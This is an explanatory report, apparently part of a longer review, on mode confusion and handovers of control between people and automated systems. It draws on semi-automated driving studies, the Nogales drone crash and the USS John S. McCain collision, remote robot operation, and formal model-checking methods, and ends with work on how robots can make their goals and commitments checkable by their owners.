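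The simulator results are only weak evidence for letting the software switch, because the 16 people had produced the operator-only results seven months earlier, in the same maze, and may have improved with practice. When either the operator or the software could switch, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and none for four people, so those switches alone can hardly have produced the 44-second gain. The software may have helped indirectly, by letting people stop worrying about the robot. One participant said that even if they neglected it completely, "at least it will do something meaningful."

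The experiment with a real robot was a fairer test, because each person tried all three arrangements and the order varied. Participants searched a corridor and two offices for hazard signs and victims, which were represented by toys. They finished about 38 seconds faster when they could switch modes than with teleoperation alone. When the software could also switch modes, their times did not differ reliably from those in either of the other arrangements.

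Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others struggled to get past a box in a doorway. The software detected only that the robot was falling behind its ideal progress, and switched to autonomy. Runs with more of these switches took longer (a correlation of 0.68), but the slow progress may have caused the switches, since slow progress triggers them. The operators should have known who was in control, because the system announced every switch it made. However, it gave only the new level of autonomy, not the reason for the switch, and it could not detect that an operator had stopped on purpose.

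### Drivers who share control with a car

Researchers have measured confusion about control most thoroughly in partly automated cars. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. Some cars offer both, so the driver's duties can change several times in one journey. *Who is driving?* (de Goede, Cleij and colleagues, 2025), a study for a Dutch ministry, uses the term mode confusion specifically for uncertainty and misconceptions about who has what control over the driving task at a given moment.

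*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, 2025) traces the confusion to three causes. Drivers may misperceive what the system is doing, for example by thinking that cruise control is slowing the car for traffic when a hill is slowing it. They may be wrong about what the system can do, for example by believing that emergency braking detects every kind of obstacle. Or they may misjudge what its limits mean for safety, and look away from the road in a car that can't handle merging traffic. Degani's sources of mode problems in cockpits largely cover the first two causes. The third matters more in a car, where the change of mode also changes what the driver is allowed to do.

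The TNO team tested a BMW 740d near Düsseldorf. Its modes range from manual driving to a Level 3 function called Personal Pilot, which works at up to 60 km/h. On one drive, Personal Pilot had been active for a few seconds when the traffic ahead sped up and the car signalled the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but nothing happened. He was touching the steering wheel too lightly for the car to detect his grip, and under the international regulation for these systems, pressing the accelerator ends Level 3 driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. For a moment he believed he was driving while the software still had control. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could have responded to the pedal with a spoken reminder to grip the wheel.

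The manual was not a reliable guide to these transitions. Its wording led the testers to expect that the car's hands-free Level 2 mode would start by itself when conditions allowed. On the road, the display showed the mode as ready, but it started only when the driver let go of the wheel. On another drive, the car displayed a message that Personal Pilot was ending soon, with no countdown. The driver took this as an early reminder until a sudden alarm signaled that he had to take over.

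Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, counted errors on a public highway in Gothenburg. Sixteen people drove a Volvo with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes for about 45 minutes. The Level 3 mode was a simulation, in which a hidden driver in the back seat took over whenever the participant activated it. The researchers observed the following:

- Three drivers switched off Level 2 by accident six times in all, by pressing a pedal, and did not understand why it had stopped.
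- Drivers tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it was unavailable. The paper is inconsistent about how many drivers did this, giving four in the text and 15 in its table of counts.
- Five drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, 11 times in all, although the researchers had told them to keep hold of it.
- Three drivers kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, which was unnecessary but harmless. One said he was trying to work out the difference between the two systems.
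- Three drivers were unsure which mode they were in after their first request to take over.

Two of the three drivers in the last group expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had used before Level 3, but it returned to manual driving. An earlier survey found that drivers preferred to go to manual after such a request, so neither rule will match everyone's expectations. Kim and colleagues recommend using one rule consistently so that drivers can learn it.

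Unlike the Gothenburg drives, every automated run in George and colleagues' simulator study included an emergency. The 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. In each automated run, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision. Participants drove with the traded control described earlier and with haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation turn the wheel together and the driver can feel the automation's force.

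Drivers did worse under traded control than under shared control. They reacted later (by 1.33 standard deviations), applied a higher maximum torque (by 0.57), and had a lower minimum time to collision (by 0.35). Part of the delay may come from how the researchers timed reactions. In shared control, they counted a reaction once the driver's force opposed the automation's, but in traded control only once authority passed to the driver. The time to collision doesn't depend on this timing, though that difference was smaller and less certain (p = 0.03). All the drivers knew that the automation might fail, so the results may understate how slowly an unsuspecting driver would react.

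Drivers tended to report more control in the runs where they reacted later, so their sense of control was a poor guide to their performance. They felt that the car understood them less when they and the automation pushed against each other harder, although the car followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone. The automation stayed switched on throughout each failure, so drivers could know the mode and still be wrong about what the car would do. The study therefore measures how people recover from a failure more than whether they know who is in control.

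### Why a wrong action does not prove confusion

The five drivers in Gothenburg who let go of the wheel in Level 2 may have thought they were in Level 3. But in two of the 11 cases the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, as if to test whether the car could steer itself. Some drivers may also have misunderstood the instructions.

Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver in Level 2 who answers a text from their spouse. The driver may believe the car is in Level 3, which would be mode confusion, or may know it is in Level 2 and decide that the text is more important, which is deliberate misuse. An observer would see the same thing in both cases. Correct behaviour is ambiguous too, because a confused driver may do the right thing by luck or because the display prompts it.

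None of the common measures fully removes this ambiguity. A slow takeover may mean that the driver was confused, tired or distracted. Heart rate and skin measurements can show that a driver is stressed but not why, and poor performance on a second task may only mean that driving was hard work. Researchers can use questionnaires to ask drivers directly about their beliefs, but drivers can misread the questions or misjudge their own understanding. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a method that combines a test of the driver's knowledge with gaze and driving data, which takes longer but can rule out more explanations.

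The same caution applies to the owner who pulls on a plate while her robot is in its carrying state. She may think the robot is ready to hand the plate over, or she may know it isn't and be in a hurry.

### Nogales and the John S. McCain

Professionals also lose track of which workstation is in control when control moves between them. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection used to patrol the border, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to the NTSB's investigation, the aircraft's ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Either console could control the aircraft. Both had the same lever, which controlled the engine when its console was flying the aircraft and the camera's iris when it was not.

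When the pilot's console froze, he moved control of the aircraft to the camera console without first matching the positions of the levers, as the checklist required. The lever on the camera console was in a position that, on a flying console, cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped as soon as control moved. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not work out why. The crew then cut the radio link because the aircraft was programmed to climb and fly a preset route if it lost the link, but it could not climb without an engine. Nobody was hurt.

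The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. Control had moved to the right place and the pilot knew where it was, but he didn't realise that an old camera setting had become a command to the engine.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, as the destroyer USS John S. McCain approached the busy Singapore Strait, its crew did not know which station controlled the steering. The helmsman had been controlling both steering and speed, and the commanding officer ordered a sailor at the next station to take over the speed. While transferring the engine controls on their touch screens, the sailors also transferred the steering without realising it. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering.

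The steering still worked, but from the other station. The helmsman had been holding slight right rudder to keep the ship straight, and when control moved, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began turning left. The crew tried to slow down, but the two propellers were controlled separately, and at first only the left one slowed, which tightened the turn. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died.

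The NTSB said the main cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. It also named the steering system's backup manual mode as a contributing factor, because it let one station take over steering without the other's agreement.

A robot's designers could require the person giving up control to release it and the person receiving it to accept. That would have caught the mistake on the McCain, but it would also delay an owner who needs to stop a robot from tipping a pan of hot oil. A better rule would let anyone nearby stop the robot immediately but require an agreed transfer before someone new can steer it. The Nogales crash suggests that the robot should also ignore the positions of the new controller's levers and joysticks until that person has confirmed them.

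### Remote help

A remote person can influence a robot without driving it. In a 2024 post about what it calls fleet response, the robotaxi company Waymo explained that its cars can send a person a question about a confusing scene, such as an unusual arrangement of traffic cones. The person looks at the car's camera views and answers. They can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. Waymo says the car's software evaluates this input, does not rely on it alone, and remains in control of the driving.

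A command from a remote driver would move the car directly, so a dropped connection could leave nobody steering. A suggestion changes the information the car's software uses to choose its next movement, so if the connection fails, the software is still driving and checking for collisions.

But a suggestion can decide what happens. If the software asks because it cannot tell whether a road is open, it may have no evidence to contradict an assistant who wrongly says yes. The assistant has then in effect decided where the car goes, even though the software controls the steering. A useful record would show who was steering and whose answer the route depended on. It would also show how often the software rejected a suggestion, which would help outsiders judge how independent the software is.

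Owners of 1X's NEO can schedule remote experts to drive the robot. In October 2025, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that an operator cannot take control without the owner's approval, and that owners can put areas of the home off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view. Owners can therefore tell from the booking and their approval when to expect a remote operator. Lights at NEO's ears also signal its status.

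These safeguards mostly inform the person with the app. A visitor who finds the robot loading the dishwasher has not seen the booking, and cannot reliably tell from its movements whether software or a person is moving the arms. An indicator on the robot would help visitors if it showed who is actually in control. An indicator that followed the schedule would be wrong whenever a session started late or ran over. The household may also want to know when an expert is watching without controlling the robot, because that affects their privacy.

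### One operator, several robots

A remote expert may look after more than one robot. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can handle. It depends on neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). NT is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT is how long the operator needs to bring it back to a good level.

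Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each robot can clear tables for 120 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 30 seconds to help it. Fan-out is 120 / 30 + 1 = 5 robots, because while one robot works for 120 seconds, the operator can help four others for 30 seconds each and return to the first when it needs help.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that robots need help at convenient intervals. If two drop a plate at the same moment, one has to wait. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the formula, including the time before the operator notices that a robot needs help.

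Olsen and Goodrich divided interaction time into choosing a robot, switching to its context, solving its problem and expressing a command. Confusion about control is most likely during the switch. An operator who returns to a robot after two minutes away has to find out again what it is doing, which subtasks remain, why it stopped, and whether its software, its owner or another remote expert now has control. The room may have changed too. The operator may also assume that this robot is in the same mode as the one they just left.

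If this relearning adds 15 seconds to each visit, interaction time rises to 45 seconds and fan-out falls to 120 / 45 + 1, or about 3.7, so the operator can keep only three robots fully occupied. With five, a full round would take 225 seconds, and each robot would be idle for 60 of them. The operator could save the 15 seconds per visit by skipping the relearning, but would then give commands based on what each robot was doing at the last visit.

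## Finding mode confusions by formal analysis

When a cordless phone rings in someone's hand, pressing a button answers the call. When it rings in its cradle, lifting the handset answers the call, and pressing the same button then hangs up. *Avoiding Mode Confusion in Service Robots* (Lankenau, 2001) uses this phone to explain how engineers can look for mode confusion without waiting for an accident. Engineers describe the phone as a state machine, which is a list of its states and the events that move it from one to another. They describe the user's beliefs about the phone as a second state machine. For example, the user might believe that pressing the button always answers a call. A program called a model checker then tries every possible sequence of events on both machines and reports any sequence after which the two no longer match. Lankenau's phone has only five states, so a person could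 check it by hand, but autopilots and robots have far more.

### An autopilot that climbed past its altitude

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that makes the aircraft stop climbing at the selected altitude. Shortly before the aircraft gets there, the autopilot automatically switches to a mode that levels it off, and this switch disarms capture. If the pilot then selects a climb mode, the levelling-off ends and nothing is left to stop the climb.

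The captain did this by turning the vertical speed wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot had switched. The aircraft passed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. He said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and intervened. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, described the MD-88 autopilot with two variables. One was the pitch mode, which had four possible values, and the other was whether capture was armed. Six rules changed them, four for the pilot's actions and two for the aircraft nearing and reaching the selected altitude. The pilot's mental model needed only one variable, which Rushby called ideal capture. It turned on when the pilot armed capture and off when the aircraft arrived or the pilot disarmed it. The two descriptions agreed as long as this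 condition held:

ideal capture = (capture armed OR pitch mode is levelling off)

The condition is that the pilot should expect the aircraft to level off exactly when the autopilot is set to do so. The variables allow at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Murφ, the checking program, found that the condition failed and printed a sequence of events that led to the failure. Under Rushby's rules, three events are enough: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a climb mode. The pilot then still expects the aircraft to level off, but capture is disarmed and the levelling-off mode has ended.

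Rushby knew about the incident beforehand, so this showed that the method could reproduce a known problem. He wrote that he had no idea whether his rules matched the real autopilot. He deliberately left out the actual altitude and let events happen in impossible orders, such as reaching an altitude before nearing it. If a model that allows too many behaviours never reaches a bad state, a more accurate model with fewer behaviours won't either. But the looser model can raise false alarms, which an analyst has to recognise and remove by adding detail.

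### The user's expectations as a specification

Rushby's condition requires the autopilot and the mental model to agree exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, argue that this is stricter than necessary. They treat the user's mental model as a specification that the machine must implement. The machine must do everything the user thinks certain and nothing the user thinks impossible. When users know they can't predict what will happen, the machine may do anything they consider possible.

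Suppose the owner of a table-clearing robot expects it to pick up either a plate or a glass next. She won't be surprised if it always picks up plates first, but she will be if it picks up the newspaper or nothing at all.

Bredereke and Lankenau express this in CSP, a mathematical notation for describing systems by the events they take part in. A trace is a sequence of events that a system can perform. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse after it. If S is what the user expects and P is the machine as the user perceives it, P refines S when

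traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

The condition on traces rules out the robot that takes the newspaper. The condition on failures rules out the robot that does nothing.

Bredereke and Lankenau adjust both the machine and the user's mental model before comparing them. They pass the machine's events through a function that represents the user's senses, because a warning tone that the user doesn't hear cannot correct the user's expectations. They pass the mental model through what the user believes about those senses. They then remove everything irrelevant to safety. In these simplified descriptions, a mode is a "potential future behaviour", meaning the set of failures possible from that point on. Mode confusion occurs when the simplified machine does not refine the simplified expectation. Other surprises, such as an odd but harmless order of picking up plates, are only automation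 surprises.

This also gives an answer to how modes differ from states, which engineers still argue about. In *The States and Modes debate*, a mailing-list discussion from May 2026, one participant complained that INCOSE, the international body for systems engineering, distinguishes states from modes without rigorously defining the difference. For Bredereke and Lankenau, a mode is a state of the simplified description, so two internal states count as one mode if the difference between them can never affect the user's safety.

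Refinement suits robots that take high-level instructions better than exact agreement does, because an owner cannot be expected to predict the order in which the robot will handle every plate. Under refinement, however, an owner who thinks the robot might do anything can never be confused by it, because every robot refines that expectation. Bredereke and Lankenau accept this and treat insufficient knowledge as a separate problem. A robot that passes the check may therefore still be unusable if the owner's expectation is too vague to act on.

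### The Rolland wheelchair

Bredereke and Lankenau tested their approach on Rolland, a powered wheelchair with a computer, sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The user steers with a joystick, but the software makes indirect mode changes. It brakes for obstacles and can steer around them. Afterwards, it steers back to the original heading if the user has not moved the joystick.

They worked out the wheelchair's behaviour from its source code. For the mental model they interviewed one experienced user, Lankenau himself, who could write down his expectations in CSP. The full descriptions were too large to check. They therefore simplified them, for example by reducing speeds between −42 and 84 centimetres per second to "standing still", "slow" and "fast". One check of the simplified versions covered about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions. The work revealed the following confusions:

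- **Hidden obstacles.** In a forward turn, the back of the wheelchair swings outwards and may approach an obstacle behind the user's head. The wheelchair brakes or changes course, and the user sees no reason for it. Bredereke and Lankenau noticed this while describing the user's senses, before they ran the checker.
- **Steering at a standstill.** Lankenau believed that the steering returned to straight ahead whenever the speed was zero. In fact, the wheelchair can change its steering angle while standing still, which may decide whether it can get around an obstacle just in front of it.
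- **Slow senses.** A user can push the joystick forward and then to the right before feeling the wheelchair accelerate, so it seems not to have responded. Bredereke and Lankenau did not consider this serious at wheelchair speeds.

The second finding is the best evidence for the method, because Lankenau knew the wheelchair well and had seen its code. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke lists another finding from an earlier analysis. The user's simplified model did not correctly track the old joystick position, which determines whether the wheelchair steers back after an obstacle.

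Bredereke and Lankenau dealt with these problems mostly by changing the model of the user, and the checker then found no further mode confusion. They corrected Lankenau's belief about the steering, added the blind spot to his knowledge of his own senses, and assumed that the wheelchair reacts slowly enough for his senses to keep up. The proof holds only for this user, and only while his mental model stays the same. They also suggested a light that shows when the wheelchair is avoiding an obstacle. This would probably help an ordinary user more, and they see little potential in teaching people about the limits of their senses.

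They classify mode confusions by cause, and each cause leads to recommendations.

| Cause | Example on Rolland | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The user has incorrect knowledge of the machine | Steering at a standstill | Document exactly what the machine does, so that training can be complete |
| The user leaves out something that matters for safety | The old joystick position | Mark the safety-relevant parts of that document |
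| The user does not perceive an event correctly | Hidden obstacles, slow senses | Check that users can sense every safety-relevant event, and that they notice it |
| The user knows the rules but loses track | None reported | Make the machine's behaviour deterministic, so that users have only one possible outcome to follow |

A robot with a language-model planner can hardly follow the last recommendation literally. But Bredereke and Lankenau's remedy for an unpredictable choice is to add a signal showing the user what the software has chosen, and a planner can provide such a signal.

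### Combining the machine with the user's model

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method for checking whether a display shows operators enough information. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani had experienced the problem in his own car. He set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then used the accelerator to drive at 60 and forgot about the setting. About ten miles later he took an exit and lifted his foot, expecting the car to coast. When its speed fell to just below 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt and he lost control, though he hit nobody. The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was waiting to take over or was merely switched on, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from them what would happen.

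Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, start from the machine, the user's task, the interface and the user model. The user model is what the interface, manual and training tell the user about how the machine behaves. The task determines which modes the user must be able to tell apart. An analyst then runs the machine and the user model together, so that each state of the combined model is a pair consisting of the machine's actual state and the state the user believes it is in. Degani and Heymann look for three kinds of bad pair:

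- In an **error state**, the user model gives the wrong mode.
- In a **blocking state**, the machine can make a change that the user is meant to follow but that the user model does not include.
- In an **augmenting state**, the user model includes an action that is not available in the machine.

One of their examples is a vehicle transmission with three gears and eight internal states. Low gear has three of these states. When the driver shifts up, two of them lead to medium gear and the third leads to high, so a driver who sees only "low" on the display cannot predict which gear comes next. Splitting "low" into two labels solves this, and the driver then needs four labels in total rather than one for each of the eight states.

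### A delivery robot with two labels

The same method can find a mode confusion in a simple delivery robot. Suppose its operator works in another room and has a screen that shows "ready" when the robot is idle and "busy" otherwise. The robot has five states and nine transitions.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Operator presses send | Delivering |
| Delivering | Operator presses pause | Paused |
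| Delivering | Robot arrives | Idle |
| Delivering | Robot loses its position | Recovering |
| Paused | Operator presses resume | Delivering |
| Paused | Robot loses its position | Recovering |
| Recovering | Robot finds its position | Paused |
| Recovering | Operator presses resume | Remotely driven |
| Remotely driven | Robot arrives | Idle |

A paused robot can lose track of its position when someone pushes it out of the way. While recovering, it stands still and looks for landmarks. Pressing resume during recovery calls a remote driver to finish the delivery, because the software cannot drive without knowing where the robot is. A button has no effect in a state where the table does not list it. A separate emergency stop works in every state, so the analysis can leave it out.

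According to the manual, "ready" means the robot is free, "busy" means it has a delivery, pause interrupts a delivery and resume continues it. An operator who has read this can believe that the robot is free, delivering or paused. If she presses a button only when the manual gives her a reason to, the combined model reaches eight of the 5 × 3 = 15 possible pairs of robot state and belief. The last column gives the robot's new state first and her new belief second.

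| Robot's state | Operator's belief | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Free | Send → delivering / delivering |
| Delivering | Delivering | Pause → paused / paused; arrives → idle / free; loses position → recovering / delivering |
| Paused | Paused | Resume → delivering / delivering; loses position → recovering / paused |
| **Recovering** | **Paused** | **Resume → remotely driven / delivering**; finds position → paused / paused |
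| Recovering | Delivering | Pause → recovering / paused; finds position → paused / delivering |
| Paused | Delivering | Pause → paused / paused; loses position → recovering / delivering |
| Remotely driven | Delivering | Pause → remotely driven / paused; arrives → idle / free |
| Remotely driven | Paused | Resume → remotely driven / delivering; arrives → idle, with no matching belief |

Her belief is right in the first three pairs and wrong in the other five, which are error states. Four events lead to the surprise with resume. She sends the robot out and pauses it, somebody pushes it aside, and she presses resume. She expects the software to continue the delivery, but a person she does not know about starts driving the robot around the building with its cameras on.

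The other kinds of bad pair occur too. If the robot is being driven remotely but she believes it is delivering by itself, the pair is an augmenting state, because in her model pause interrupts the robot, but in fact it does nothing. If she presses pause, she will believe the robot is paused. This new pair is a blocking state, because the screen changes to "ready" when the robot arrives, and in her model that cannot happen while the robot is paused.

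The smallest display change that removes the surprise is a third label, "lost", shown only while the robot is recovering. The manual also needs a sentence explaining that pressing resume while "lost" is showing calls a remote driver. If "lost" changes to "busy" by itself, the robot has found its position and is paused. If it changes after she presses resume, a remote driver has taken over. The combined model now has only five pairs, and her belief is right in all of them. Two labels can never be enough, because a delivering robot can become idle or start recovering without any button press, and the buttons do different things in these three states.

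This solution relies on the operator remembering which buttons she pressed. Andre and Degani require the display to be sufficient without any memory of the past. A colleague who takes over halfway through a delivery would see "busy" and not know whether the robot was delivering, paused or under a remote driver's control. Meeting this stricter requirement would take five labels, one for each state.

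The new label also does not help if it appears too late. The MD-88's display changed correctly, but only a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel. Similarly, the robot could lose its position just before the operator presses resume. A safer design would give the remote driver a separate button, so that a badly timed press of resume would do nothing. But that would change the robot itself, which Heymann and Degani take as given.

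### Where the models come from

All of these results depend on assumptions about what the user believes. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, prefer a generic mental model to a particular person's, because they want to know whether the design is prone to confusion. Training materials can supply such a model for pilots. Assuming a generic model is less justified for a householder, who may never have opened the manual.

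An analyst can also model people's mistakes, such as skipping a step or doing it too early. In *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, Askarpour (2020) surveyed formal models of people who work beside robots. She found that detailed models of human thinking must be heavily simplified before a checker can use them, and that models based on probabilities need large amounts of data. Her summary table lists only one approach, from her own earlier work, as both formalised and suitable for collaborative robots. She focused on physical safety and left out studies of interfaces, so her survey offers little evidence of how well anyone can model confusion about a screen.

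Some formal checks do not require a mental model. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) checked a specification and found 23 transitions where it allowed different behaviours and 52 where the interface did not make the system's internal state clear to a driver. This kind of check can show that a display leaves something out, but not whether the omission will mislead anyone.

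Quantities that change continuously cause further difficulty, because a checker has to reduce them to a few values. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* examines an incident on Tarom flight 381, in which an Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised the crew. It combines model checking with simulation because model checking alone had difficulty with this system. When a complete state machine is impractical, engineers can use a broader hazard analysis called STPA. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) use it in *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion* to examine each human or automatic controller's model of the system's state.

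A vision-language-action model is even harder to check because there is no list of modes to work from. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition still applies in principle, since it depends only on what a machine may do next, not on how it works inside. But they also assume that designers and users agree on which events matter, as happens with the buttons and lights in a cockpit. A robot's camera can capture an unlimited variety of scenes, so a checker cannot go through them all.

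Engineers can still check the software around the learned model. They can describe the subtask "pick up the glass" as something that may succeed, fail or never finish, without specifying when each will happen. By Rushby's argument about loose models, if the planner and the screen cause no confusion under any of these outcomes, they will cause none under whichever of them actually occurs. The guarantee covers only the listed outcomes. If the robot picks up the vase instead and reports success, the task queue, the screen and the operator's belief will match but all be wrong.

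## How an instruction becomes a commitment the operator can check

If a robot has classed the vase as a dish, a screen that shows "clearing the table" will not reveal the mistake. The mistake is easiest to correct before the robot moves, when one more sentence from the owner can be enough. To catch it then, she has to find out which goal the robot has taken on, what would make it stop pursuing that goal, and which steps it has planned.

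### Goals that persist

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot called Bobby, whose owner sends it out for beer. On the way it meets the owner's partner, who tells it to go home and clean. Before it starts cleaning, a friend asks it to clear snow off a car. Bobby drops each task for the next and finishes none of them. After a software update, Bobby keeps its tasks but leaves each one until just before the deadline, so when an open bridge delays it on the way to the shop, the household gets no dinner. A third version can schedule tasks but not reschedule them. When the partner orders three hours of cleaning at noon, Bobby misses its two o'clock shopping trip, and the owner finds out at six, when there is no dinner.

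The story is modelled on one by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, whose paper "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990) defined what the first Bobby lacks. They called it a persistent goal. For a robot x and a state of affairs p, such as "the table is clear", the definition is:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

GOAL(x, LATER p) means that x has the goal of making p true later. BEL means that x believes something, which for a robot means that its stored description of the world includes it. □¬p means that p will never be true, and BEFORE(a, b) means that a must happen before b can. In words, the robot has the goal of clearing the table, believes the table is not clear yet, and keeps the goal until it believes either that the table is clear or that it never will be.

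Under this definition, an owner who says "never mind" has no effect. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version that makes the goal depend on a reason, q, such as "the owner wants the table cleared". The robot may then also drop the goal when it believes q is false, so the condition for dropping it becomes:

BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q)

A robot that takes orders needs this version, because q ties the goal to the person who gave it.

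Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later named three strategies that differ in when a commitment ends. Under blind commitment, the robot stops only when it believes it has succeeded. Under single-minded commitment, it also stops when it believes success is impossible. Under open-minded commitment, it keeps going only as long as it still has the underlying goal. The owner can't tell which strategy her robot follows by looking at it. If the kitchen door is locked, a blindly committed robot will wait outside with its plate indefinitely, while a single-minded one may give up at once.

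Each of these endings depends on what the robot believes. If its camera misses a glass behind the vase, the robot can drop the goal, as the definition allows, and leave the glass on the table. Whether a goal is "impossible" is also a matter of judgement, since someone may later unlock a door that is locked now. In practice, a designer has to choose a time limit or a number of attempts, and the owner needs to know which.

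Commitments also rest on assumptions. Van Zee and colleagues let a robot adopt an intention as long as it does not believe that the preconditions are false. The robot Bobby can plan to cook for guests without knowing for certain that they are coming, but it should drop the dinner if it learns that they aren't. An owner can check a short list of such assumptions faster than a long list of steps, but she may need some of the steps too, because a consistent plan can include one that no owner would approve. In one example, Bobby can afford either food or cleaning equipment but intends to buy both. If the only way to afford both is to rob a bank between the two purchases, the logic may imply that Bobby will rob the bank.

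### The duty to tell the other side

A persistent goal describes only one agent, so a robot that finds the kitchen door locked could drop its goal without telling the owner upstairs, who would go on relying on it. Under Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions, if two parties are jointly committed to a goal and one comes to believe that it is finished, impossible or pointless, that party must tell the other. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) quotes this requirement as a persistent goal "to make the status of the goal mutually known".

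Something is mutually known when both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. A notification on the owner's phone does not achieve this, because the robot has no evidence that she has read it. Tapping "OK" comes close enough to mutual knowledge for household purposes. Until she does that, the robot's duty continues, and it should try another way of reaching her. The third Bobby failed in this duty. By noon its schedule showed that three hours of cleaning would overlap with the shopping, and it could have told both people then.

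Fernandez Castro and colleagues describe a commitment as an assurance by one party that leads another to expect something, where both know this. They combine two philosophical views of what commitments are for. On the functional view, commitments make people easier to predict by reducing uncertainty about whether a partner wants to take part, how the two will divide the work, and whether both know that they agree. On the normative view, commitments create obligations. An owner who only predicted that the robot would take the glass first may be surprised if it takes a plate, but if the robot had assured her that it would leave the vase alone, she is entitled to object when it picks the vase up. Because a reproach means nothing to a robot, the obligation has to be implemented in practice as programmed repairs, such as putting the vase back and explaining what happened.

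Fernandez Castro and colleagues use the example of Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around the Space City museum between 2002 and 2005. When Rackham decided to give a tour, its software recorded the robot's commitment. It recorded that the visitor knew once Rackham had told them, and it recorded the visitor's commitment when they agreed to come. Each entry was therefore based on an observable event, which is what makes a commitment checkable. But Rackham used these records mostly while setting up a tour, and little afterwards. Fernandez Castro and colleagues propose that such a guide should also make clear that the visitor is expected to follow and the robot to match the visitor's pace, and respond when either fails to do so. They had not implemented the proposal, so nobody yet knows whether visitors would benefit.

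### Commitment to a goal and commitment to a plan

A robot can carry out every step of its plan and still fail. In *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gomez, Sridharan and Riley (2019) give the example of a robot that has to take two books to the library and can carry only one at a time. It delivers the first book, but somebody removes that book while the robot is fetching the second. A robot committed only to the plan delivers the second book and stops as if it had succeeded, because it has no steps left. A robot committed to the goal notices that the first book is missing, makes a new plan and goes to find it.

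Gomez and colleagues built the second kind of robot by storing the goal together with the plan, under one name. At each step, the software uses its observations to check whether the remaining actions would still achieve the goal. If not, it marks the plan as futile, stops it and makes another. The robot they compared it with checked only the effects of its current action. They ran about 800 pairs of simulated trials in each of five situations. The table shows how often each robot achieved the goal.

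| What happens | Robot that tracks only its current action | Robot that tracks the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unexpected | 100% | 100% |
| Someone else brings the second book to the library | 100% | 100% |
| The second book is not where the robot expected it | 72% | 100% |
| The robot comes across the second book earlier than planned | 73% | 100% |
| Someone removes the first book after delivery | 0% | 100% |

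The zero follows from the design, because a robot that never looks at the first book again cannot discover that it has gone. The table therefore doesn't measure how often such a failure would occur in homes or offices. When nothing unexpected happened, the robot without goal tracking needed only 81% as much time as the robot with it. But when someone else had already brought the second book, it took about three times as long, because it kept searching for that book. In about 50 trials on each of two physical robots, removing goal tracking cut success from 100% to roughly 60%.

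An owner who approves a plan may want the robot to commit only to the result, or also to how it gets there. If she only wants the plates in the kitchen, the robot can change its route without asking. If she approved the plan because the route avoided a sleeping dog, the robot needs her approval again before changing it. A robot that stores only "approved" can't distinguish these cases, so it should ask which parts of the plan matter to her.

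### Reading back and asking

To work together, two people each need evidence that the other has understood. The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "common ground" for what they believe they share. One person presents a message, and the other accepts it by showing how they understood it. *Robot-Proxy Grounding* (Stubbs, 2008) applies this theory to robots.

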